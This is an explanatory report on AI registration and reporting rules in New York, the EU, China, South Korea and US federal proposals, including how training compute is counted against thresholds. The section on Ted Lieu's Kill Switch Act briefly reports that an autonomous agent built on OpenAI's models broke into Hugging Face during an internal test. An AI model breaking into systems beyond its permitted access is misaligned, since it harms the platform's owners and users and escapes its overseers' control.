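# Mandatory registration of AI compute and training runs: how broad its scope and purpose should be

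## What a registration duty is, and what scope and purpose mean

A registration duty legally requires certain people to record themselves, or things they own or make, in an official register. Most countries keep registers of cars, aircraft, companies and land, and many keep registers of guns, dangerous pathogens or particular chemicals. Registration duties for artificial intelligence are more recent. China announced a register of algorithms in 2021, according to the research organisation Convergence Analysis (2024), and the European Union and New York State have since written their own duties. Legislators drafting such a rule must decide how many people and things it should cover, and whether officials may use the register only for purposes that the law names in advance.

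New York requires large AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to register by 1 January 2027 through an online portal that the state opened on 10 November 2026, Infobae reported in *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company must register if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies file with DIGIT, a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

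The registration clause is section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, which the State Senate publishes as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The company must give its names, main address, New York offices, principal owners and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and most listed companies will have no owner that large.

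Nothing on that list concerns what the company trains. DIGIT can require more information in the statement, but for now it learns about models in other ways. The developer publishes a report with each new model and sends the office a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months. A legislator could widen the register's scope by adding every training run and every data centre to the form, or by dropping the revenue threshold so that start-ups have to file too. She could also widen its purpose without changing the form, by letting the tax office, the police or the military read it. These two kinds of widening are easy to confuse, but they call for different arguments.

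### Registration and its neighbours

People often confuse registration with four other duties, and cars are subject to all five. An owner registers a car by giving an office her name and the car's identification number, which a clerk enters in a record. Notification is a duty to tell an authority that something has happened or will happen, without asking permission. In many countries, for example, an owner must report selling or scrapping her car. Public disclosure makes information available to everybody, as when a manufacturer prints a car's fuel consumption on a showroom label. A licence is permission that someone needs before an activity is lawful, and an official can refuse it, as when a learner fails the driving test. In an audit, someone other than the person who made a claim checks whether it is true, as when an engineer measures a car's exhaust emissions and compares them with the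 maker's published figure.

New York's Act contains three of these. Large developers must register, notify (by reporting a critical safety incident within 72 hours) and disclose (by publishing their safety procedures). The Act requires neither a licence nor an independent audit, whereas a similar Illinois law requires audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York has instead set up a testing centre at Binghamton University, but the centre can study only what companies make public, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026).

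Not all three duties apply to every developer. According to the table of duties in the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), every frontier developer, meaning every company that trains above the compute threshold, must file incident reports and a basic report on each new model. Only the large ones must register. So a developer with a very big model but only $400 million in revenue has to report its accidents to an office that has no entry for it. If that developer doesn't report, the office can't notice by checking its register.

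Registration is most easily confused with licensing, because both can forbid an activity until a form is filed. In most countries nobody may drive an unregistered car on a public road, and in New York no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file. But a licensing official can refuse permission even when the form is complete and truthful. Section 1428 gives DIGIT no ground for turning a developer away because its model seems dangerous. If the legislature added one, the same form would become a licence application.

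In ordinary usage, "registration" has a looser meaning, which can distort comparisons. Convergence Analysis describes AI model registries as databases to which developers submit a model, usually before release, and takes the registration of medicines as the precedent. But it also says that a drug maker must show safety and efficacy in clinical trials before the public can buy the drug. A regulator who can keep a product off the market on such evidence is granting licences, even if the procedure is called registration. Any benefits of drug approval are therefore very little evidence for simply keeping a list of drugs.

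### Scope, stated purpose and permitted uses

A registration law fixes scope, stated purpose and permitted uses, and its drafters can change any one of them without touching the others.

Scope covers who must register, what they must enter, and when. Lawyers use "trigger" for the fact that brings someone under the duty. In New York, the trigger combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The company must file its statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported facts change materially.

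The stated purpose of a register is the use that the law or the authority names when creating it. Section 1428 states no purpose. The legislature's findings for the Act as a whole mention giving government and the public timely and accurate information, and monitoring dangerous capabilities as they emerge. The incident reports and safety documents fit those aims well, but a file of names and addresses serves them mostly by giving the office someone to contact.

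Permitted uses are whatever officials may lawfully do with the data, including uses that nobody mentioned when the register began. Any use beyond the stated purpose is a secondary use, and critics often call the drift towards such uses function creep. A purpose limit is a legal rule that confines the data to named purposes. The RAISE Act contains only parts of such a limit. DIGIT may share incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies at its discretion and must consider sending them to the attorney general, but the public cannot obtain them through a freedom-of-information request. Section 1428 requires DIGIT to publish a list of the companies that have filed registration statements, without their contact details, and sets no limit on what else officials may do with the contents of those statements.

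The permitted uses of reported information can expand while the rest of the duty stays the same. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. If his legal reading is right, officials in many states could read the reports without the duty covering any more companies or information.

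Scope and purpose also vary independently in existing registers. "Few" and "many" in the table are relative. The United States, for example, has a few hundred thousand civil aircraft but well over 200 million motor vehicles.

| | One purpose | Many purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Few items | Chemical weapons and the plants that made them, which states declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention so that inspectors can verify the ban | Civil aircraft: nationality, ownership, safety notices, taxes and charges, accident inquiries |
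| Many items | Pharmacy logs of pseudoephedrine sales in the United States, kept to stop people from making methamphetamine out of cold medicine | Cars: tax, theft, safety recalls, traffic fines, crash liability, city emission zones |

The records in the left-hand column keep to one purpose only because a law limits their use. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may use confidential data from the treaty's inspectorate only in connection with their rights and duties under the treaty. The US Congress barred the use of the pharmacy logs for anything except enforcing the drug law and recalling unsafe products, so "one purpose" is a slight simplification there. The records in the right-hand column gain uses over the years, since each new use takes little extra work once the record exists.

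Someone who asks for a "narrow" AI register might mean that few people should have to register, or that officials should be able to do little with the information. A pharmacy log burdens millions of customers but lets officials do little, while an aircraft register burdens few owners and many officials consult it. New York's register clearly belongs in the top row. Its column is less clear, but probably the right one, because the register has no named purpose and no limit on how the statement can be used.

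Convergence Analysis treats the scope of a register as a sign of what its makers care about. China registered algorithms with "public opinion properties", the European Union registered systems used in ways that threaten people's rights, and the United States, in a 2023 executive order, used computing power as its criterion. This seems a fair account of what worried the drafters, but it is a poor guide to how later officials will use the information.

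### Five ways a register can have an effect

An entry in a register has no effect until somebody acts on it. This can happen in five ways, each with its own conditions.

1. An authority learns who is there. When a car's brakes turn out to be faulty, the transport office can write to every owner of that model. DIGIT will have three contacts at each large developer that files. All this takes is that most of the people under the duty comply.
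2. An investigator traces an item to its holder. A witness reads a number plate and the police look up the owner. Tracing works only if the item carries a lasting mark and if somebody updates the record at every sale.
3. Someone blocks a transaction. A dealer who has to consult a register can refuse a buyer who does not appear in it. The aim is usually to prevent diversion, the passing of a lawful good to someone who may not have it. There has to be a person at the point of sale with a duty to look. Section 1428 does not oblige a company that rents out computing power to ask whether its customer has filed.
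4. Registration triggers further duties. Once a car is on the register its owner owes an annual tax and, in many places, a periodic inspection. New York does not work this way. The compute and revenue thresholds themselves create the duty to publish a safety framework, and a company that never registers owes it all the same.
5. A later restriction becomes enforceable. A city that bans old diesel cars from its centre can photograph plates and fine the owners, because the register already links the two. With guns, this is the effect that many opponents of registration fear most, since a list of owners would make confiscation practicable. Convergence Analysis expects AI registers to support later rules of this sort, among them mandatory safety tests before release and the power to disable a risky model.

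A register may do well on one of these and do nothing on the others, so a general claim that registration works or doesn't is hard to assess. New York's register can plausibly give the state a list of the companies there, but only if they file. Section 1428 sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a statement, on top of any other penalty the Act allows. A company that went a full year without filing would owe $365,000 under that clause, less than 0.1% of the smallest revenue that brings a company under the duty. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson would not explain how the state would enforce the duty against companies that don't register.

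The five effects also show that scope and purpose are not fully independent. A purpose requires a minimum scope, since a register that lists only companies cannot be used to trace items. But scope does not limit a register to the purpose it was built for, and one built to trace cars works just as well for collecting taxes.

### What there is to count in AI

A car has an identifying number stamped into its frame, but the finished AI model that worries regulators is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers in a training run, in which computers pass very large amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust the numbers step by step until its outputs improve. Each simple calculation on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations in the run.

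A modern AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need about 3,200 years to reach New York's threshold of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips running without pause would need about 116 days. Developers therefore link thousands of chips into a compute cluster, a group connected closely enough to share a single training run. A cluster's speed is measured in operations per second, while training compute is a total number of operations. The 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, used both measures, with thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. A cluster of exactly that speed could in theory finish a run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

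Once the model is finished, the company runs it to answer users' requests, which is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the training compute, but a company may run many copies of the model for millions of people, often on the same kind of chip it used for training. A count of a company's chips therefore shows how large a training run it could carry out, but not whether it did.

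*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case for starting from hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that suppliers can withhold. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips, usually in one big data centre that draws a great deal of power. Engineers can also measure how much computation has taken place. A few companies dominate the main steps of chip production, so a registrar could begin with them. The paper's list of possible measures includes compulsory reports of training compute from developers and cloud providers, and an international chip registry. Several of its lead authors worked at OpenAI, and the group as a whole disagreed over which of the measures, if any, would be desirable.

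Computing power is a good basis for registration in that it can be counted, but it is a less reliable guide to danger. Sastry and colleagues concede that some specialised models are dangerous despite needing little compute, and that better algorithms keep changing what a developer can achieve with a given number of operations. They also advise exempting small-scale computing from any such scheme, partly to protect privacy. Their claim that computing power is easy to verify seems optimistic where officials have only the developer's own logs to check.

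How much work a register takes depends on what it lists. A register of companies, like New York's, needs each developer to say only whether it crosses the threshold. For a register of training runs, the developer would have to supply a compute total for each run and a rule for where one run ends and the next begins. New York already counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of training a model further, towards the same 10^26 threshold. A register of chips would need a serial number for every chip and a new entry each time one changed hands.

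## The registration and reporting rules made for AI so far

The AI rules that governments have written since 2021 differ in what they register or require to be reported. New York will list companies. The European Union lists models and, in a separate database, sensitive uses of AI. China lists algorithms and public AI services. For a little over a year, the US federal government asked about individual training runs and the computing clusters that could carry them out. California collects reports from developers but keeps no register.

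| Rule | What it lists | Who files | Trigger | What they report | Recipient | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 and draft rule (revoked 2025) | Training runs and clusters | Any US person or organisation | A run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above 10^20 per second, current or planned | Plans, security, holders of the weights, safety tests | Commerce Department | National defence |
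| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Models | The developer | Training above 10^25 operations | Proof that the model meets the threshold | European Commission | Early notice of models with systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, Articles 49 and 71 | AI systems for sensitive uses | The supplier, and public bodies that use the system | Before sale or use | Supplier, intended use, status, instructions | EU database, mostly public | Helping regulators and informing the public |
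| New York RAISE Act, section 1428 | Companies | Large frontier developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | DIGIT | None for the register itself |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Frontier developers | A new model, an accident, the end of a quarter | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, risk summaries | The public and the state's emergency office | Transparency |
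| China, algorithm filing (2022) | Algorithms | Online services able to sway public opinion | Ten working days after launch | Provider, type of algorithm, self-assessment | Cyberspace Administration | National security, public interest, users' rights |
| China, generative AI filing (2023) | Public AI services | The service's provider | Before public launch | Security assessment | Cyberspace Administration | The same |
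| South Korea AI Basic Act | Nothing | Developers of very large systems | Training above 10^26 operations | Results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | Safety and public trust |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | Companies | Large frontier developers | Training above 10^26 operations | Identity and ownership | An under secretary of commerce | Federal oversight |

### The federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

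Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing or showed an intent to develop. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The department also had to require anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

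The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, first sent a compulsory survey to likely developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would email BIS a short notice if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and 7 days to clarify anything BIS still didn't understand. After filing once, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

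A company planning to start a large run in September would have to report it in the notice due on 15 April, so BIS could ask about security before the run began. DIGIT will not learn about planned runs from New York's statement, which a company renews every two years.

BIS's questions would cover the company's training plans, its protections against tampering, who owned and held the model weights, the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, and other matters of safety, reliability or national security. Under the draft, the questions "must address, but may not be limited to" these topics, so a company could work out whether it had to file but not how much it would have to reveal. BIS also specified that a step that multiplies two numbers and adds a third counts as two operations, not one.

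The duty would have covered any US citizen, permanent resident or organisation that exceeded the thresholds, including universities and the foreign branches of American companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies did so, and noted that the model threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. It estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. If 15 companies filed, that would average about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. At $200 an hour, the total cost would be $1 million a year.

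The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, still thought this was too much. In comments to BIS, CCIA (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and for 60 days to answer follow-up questions. At 333 hours each, the burden on companies doesn't seem like a strong objection, although BIS did not show how it arrived at its estimate of 5,000 hours, and the real figure would depend on what it chose to ask. CCIA also argued that BIS would struggle to review so much information so quickly. This objection is harder to dismiss, because the draft includes no estimate of the hours BIS staff would need.

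BIS never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

A president cannot normally impose a reporting duty on private companies unless a statute authorizes it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that industry could supply the military. Under section 705, the president may require reports, inspect records and take testimony as needed to administer the Act. Congress specified that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS had already used section 705 to survey particular industries, usually about their staff, supply chains, finances and production.

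BIS argued that American manufacturers will need stronger AI models, because makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products and foreign competitors will build in stronger models. The government therefore has to know who is making such models. BIS said the government also needs safety test results and security details, because an unpredictable model could cause a fatal accident in a weapon and an enemy could disable an insecure one. Finally, it said adversaries might use the models to develop weapons, so officials need to know about dangerous capabilities to decide whether the defence industry requires investment in countermeasures.

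Critics, including Republican members of Congress and free-market groups, thought this stretched the Act too far. In March 2024, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". The critics argued that the Act exists to get goods produced, and that the government was not ordering any models. They saw a standing demand for safety-test results as regulation of a commercial product, which they said Congress had never authorised.

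The dispute is about whether information can be "necessary or appropriate" to administering a production law when its main use is protecting the public. The Act's wording helps BIS quite a lot, because it defines national defence to include homeland security and help for critical infrastructure, and it lets the president decide what is necessary. But BIS's reasoning would also justify many other reporting rules. For example, because soldiers need food, officials could require food companies to file safety reports every quarter indefinitely.

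The cluster reports seem the easiest part to defend, because counting the country's computing capacity is what an industrial survey normally does. The hardest part is probably the tests of whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons, because these relate to defence production only through an investment that officials might later make. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

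The legal basis also shaped the stated purpose. Much of what BIS wanted to know concerned accidents, misuse and models that escape human control, but it had to present all of this as a matter of defence supply. That purpose would have placed few limits on how officials used the data, because the Act defines "national defence" broadly enough to cover almost any use a security agency could want.

### The European Union's notifications and database

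The EU set its rules through new legislation, the AI Act of 2024. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American figure. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will, and to include the information that shows the model qualifies.

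A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, so a company that doesn't notify it may still have its model listed. Section 1428 contains no equivalent power. Developers of listed models must meet further requirements, including evaluating the models' safety and reporting serious incidents.

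These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine general-purpose model developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million, more than forty times what New York's daily penalty would total over a year.

The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, with exceptions for trade secrets. It is harder to establish how many models developers have notified to the Commission than how many the threshold should cover. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. That outside estimate relies partly on guesses about undisclosed training runs, and some of the models predate the duty to notify, so it is weak evidence of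 whether developers are complying.

The EU's database under Articles 49 and 71 covers AI systems for uses that the Act treats as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers or assessing asylum claims, regardless of compute. The supplier must register itself and the system before putting it on the market, and public authorities that use such a system must register too. The entry includes the intended use, whether the system is still on sale, the countries where it is available and, in most cases, the instructions for use. Anyone can read most of the database, but entries about policing, migration and border control go into a closed section.

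A small credit-scoring program would therefore belong in the database, while a very large general-purpose model would not, unless someone sold it for a listed use. According to the Act's preamble, the database is meant to help the Commission and national authorities in their work and to make AI more transparent to the public. EU lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk duties, and most suppliers will not have to register before December 2027.

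These differences support a finding of *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with foreign rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It found that governments are converging on the broad outline of frontier AI regulation but still disagree about definitions and scope, and that such details have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

### California, New York and Illinois

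California acted first among the American states when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a transparency law that filled a void left by Congress. The law has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it requires developers to protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to The Paypers, developers must report these incidents within 15 days.

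California does not require AI developers to register. If a developer reports nothing, officials can't tell whether it has had no accidents, has decided not to report one, or doesn't realise that the law applies to it. With a register, they would at least know which developers to ask.

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed an amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced almost all of the original text and brought the law close to California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, found that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic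 risk. New York's main additions are a dedicated office, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and the register.

The two states can therefore be compared from 2027. If DIGIT finds developers or problems that California misses, the register may be part of the reason. But its effect will be hard to separate from that of having a dedicated office, and the two states' results may differ very little because the same few companies will answer to both.

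Section 1428 calls the filing a "disclosure statement" and uses the word "registration" only once. Besides current owners, a privately held company must list everyone who held 5% or more in the previous five years. This would help an official who wanted to know whether a foreign investor had recently sold its stake, but it is a strange requirement for a safety law because it has no obvious connection to how a model behaves.

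Besides filing its statement, a large developer must pay a share of the cost of running the Act. The New York State Senate's text requires the Department of Financial Services to divide all direct and indirect costs among the large developers pro rata, but it sets no cap, gives no estimate of the total, and does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, compute or an equal split. With equal shares, an office that cost $5 million a year would charge five companies $1 million each, and adding a sixth would save each of them about $167,000. Every registered company therefore has a modest financial reason to point out a competitor that is missing from the register.

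The office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), less than two months before the registration portal opened. The testing centre at Binghamton has $55 million in donations and capital, according to Infobae, but that money is for evaluating AI systems and reviewing safety frameworks.

The penalty for failing to register may be larger than the $1,000 a day in section 1428. Under section 1427, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to transmit a document that the Act requires. A disclosure statement is arguably such a document. The daily penalty, however, applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, and the Act never defines that term, though it does define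 "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but a company facing a fine would surely raise it. The National Law Review reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

Accredited colleges and universities in New York are exempt for academic research on AI, as is Empire AI, a state-supported research computing consortium. DIGIT may accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict. The Act does not allow this for the disclosure statement, so large developers would have to file in both registers if Congress created its own without displacing New York's.

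Illinois SB 315 will require independent audits from 2027. The Paypers and Infobae describe it as otherwise similar to the other two laws, and neither outlet mentions a register. An auditor can find out whether a developer does what it promised, which an official cannot learn from a list of names. But the state still has to know which companies must be audited, and with so few frontier developers it may assume it knows them all.

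### China and South Korea

China's Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, has been collecting AI filings the longest. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation service could shape public opinion or mobilise people has had to file its algorithm within ten working days of launching the service. The company gives its name, the type of service and algorithm, its own risk assessment, and a description for publication. The regulator assigns a number, which the company must display on its website or app. The first public list, published in August 2022, had 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

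In August 2023, China introduced a rule for public generative AI services (those that produce content such as text or images). If a service could influence public opinion, the company offering it must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. Although this is officially called "filing", provincial and national officials examine the documents and test the service, and companies generally wait for them to finish before opening it to the public. The filing is therefore a licence in practice, and a count of Chinese filings is also a count of approvals.

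China's regulator reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Another 105 applications, built on models that had already been through the process, completed a lighter registration with local offices in 2024. At about the same time, BIS expected no more than 15 companies to file in the United States. The gap comes mainly from the triggers rather than the relative sizes of the two industries. China's trigger is a service that can reach the public, which includes hundreds of modest chatbots, while the American trigger was an enormous training run.

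China's rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in the mainland. A Chinese company can therefore do a very large training run and use the model internally without filing under these measures. BIS would have known about such a run months before it started, but would have learned almost nothing about a small chatbot. Chinese officials are mostly concerned with what people will read, and their register suits that purpose reasonably well, but it isn't a precedent for tracking dangerous models.

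South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. The developer of a system that took at least 10^26 operations to train and meets some other technical criteria must identify and reduce the system's risks throughout its life and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The rule closest to registration requires foreign companies above certain sizes to appoint a representative in South Korea and report the appointment to the minister, which gives the minister a contact for each company. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

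### The bills before Congress in late 2026

No mandatory federal rule has replaced section 4.2. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors. Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would go further, and at least one would create a register much like New York's.

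The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require large frontier developers to disclose their owners and to register with an under secretary in the Commerce Department, who would keep a public registry. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee and has not advanced since. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in seven weeks, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

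*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set the same compute threshold as New York and likewise count later modifications towards it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would require developers to register, and it provides for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check the developers and would need a federal licence.

The July version of the bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Registration is not on that list, and it is unclear whether New York's register would have survived. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would keep state laws that protect people more and override those that protect people less. Obernolte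 has not formally joined the revised version.

The two other main proposals go well beyond registration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and give it the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

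Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which makes it a licensing bill. Each record would describe a model and would be created when a company applied for approval. Independent verification organisations would test the models. Hashim, the newsletter's editor, writes that the bill would in effect put into law what the Trump administration already does informally.

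The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, who released an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also order a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs used to develop them.

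That last power matters for registration because training compute is one of the main inputs, and nobody can enforce a limit on it without a reliable count of how much each developer has used. The SAFE AI Act would therefore probably need something close to the run-by-run reports that BIS proposed in 2024, whether or not its drafters call this a register. Hashim welcomes all three bills and considers SAFE the strongest, but he thinks its timetable is a serious weakness. The power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost at once, while most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

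Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order them to slow down or shut off a system, according to Broadband Breakfast, whose account mentions no register. The reporting duty would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others.

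Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced that bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was taking part in an internal test and used an unreleased model. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, so it apparently would have excluded this incident on both counts. Section 1428 is not limited to systems offered to others, since it applies to a company as soon as it develops a frontier model.

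Other members of Congress have proposed rules for data centres. A bill by Representatives Beyer and Nanette Barragán concerns those above 50 megawatts. That is enough electricity for very roughly 35,000 AI chips and their cooling. At 10^15 operations per second each, those chips could reach New York's threshold in about a month. Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, introduced in July, would make data centres disclose their emissions and their energy and water use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also tie tax benefits to efficiency standards. Officials would learn from such disclosures where the large sites are and how much power they draw, but not what anyone trains there.

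Any of these bills that this Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Fifty-six seats is four short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry, could veto whatever passes. Associated Press reports that some sceptical Republicans may help. Crowell & Moring's lawyers also see openings for bipartisan legislation, but regard its scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

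## Who has to register: thresholds for compute, company size and data centres

Most of these laws and bills use training compute to decide who must file. A developer therefore has to calculate its training compute before it knows whether it must file, and the answer can depend on details that the law leaves open.

### Calculating training compute

The usual way to calculate a training run's compute is to multiply four numbers: the chips in use, the operations each chip can perform per second, the utilisation (the share of that top speed the chips reach) and the length of the run in seconds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. In a real run the chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each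 other, so utilisation is well below 100%.

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 25,000 newer chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and the chips average 40% of their top speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

25,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 operations

If a company trains a model for 90 days using 7.8 × 10^25 operations, it uses nearly eight times the EU's threshold but only 78% of New York's. The company then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it according to how well it did. New York's law counts these operations too. If they add another 2.5 × 10^25, the total comes to about 1.03 × 10^26, which is above New York's threshold. On the same chips the extra work would take 29 days, and the company would cross the threshold on day 116 of 119.

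The margin is small. If the chips had averaged 35% in the first stage, the total would be 9.3 × 10^25 and New York would not count the company as a frontier developer. Few people outside the company could tell which figure was right.

A developer can also estimate the total from the model's design. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, approximates the compute for pre-training (the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text) by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For a model on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4, he uses rough figures of 10^12 parameters and 10^13 tokens, which gives 10^25 operations. This leaves out a constant factor, usually about six. A developer knows all of these numbers before training starts.

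It is less clear which stages belong in the total. The EU's lawmakers want developers to include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance rests on pre-training alone, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% (14% in the largest case they knew of), and that other companies fine-tune the same model so often that remeasuring each time would be impractical. Their estimate of fine-tuning's size is now out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reported industry estimates of 10 to 20% for the later stages, and expected the share to rise. In the example above, the later stages' share is 24%, and that company would stay off New York's register under Heim and Koessler's rule.

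Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions without an obvious answer. When a run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, should the company count the repeated part twice? Should it count compute used to test a technique that failed to improve the model? If a model keeps learning after release, does every use add to its training compute? States with identical thresholds could answer these questions differently, so a model could fall under the law in one state but not in another. A company near the threshold also has a reason to choose the answers that keep it below.

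### How well compute tracks danger

Officials care about what a model can do, and training compute is a stand-in for that. The main support for using it this way comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as developers train it with more compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, describes how early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 had almost no skill at arithmetic until a sudden jump at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from tests that give no partial credit. The institute replies that full success is often what matters, since a sum is either right or wrong, and it treats the jumps as a reason to scrutinise the largest models most closely.

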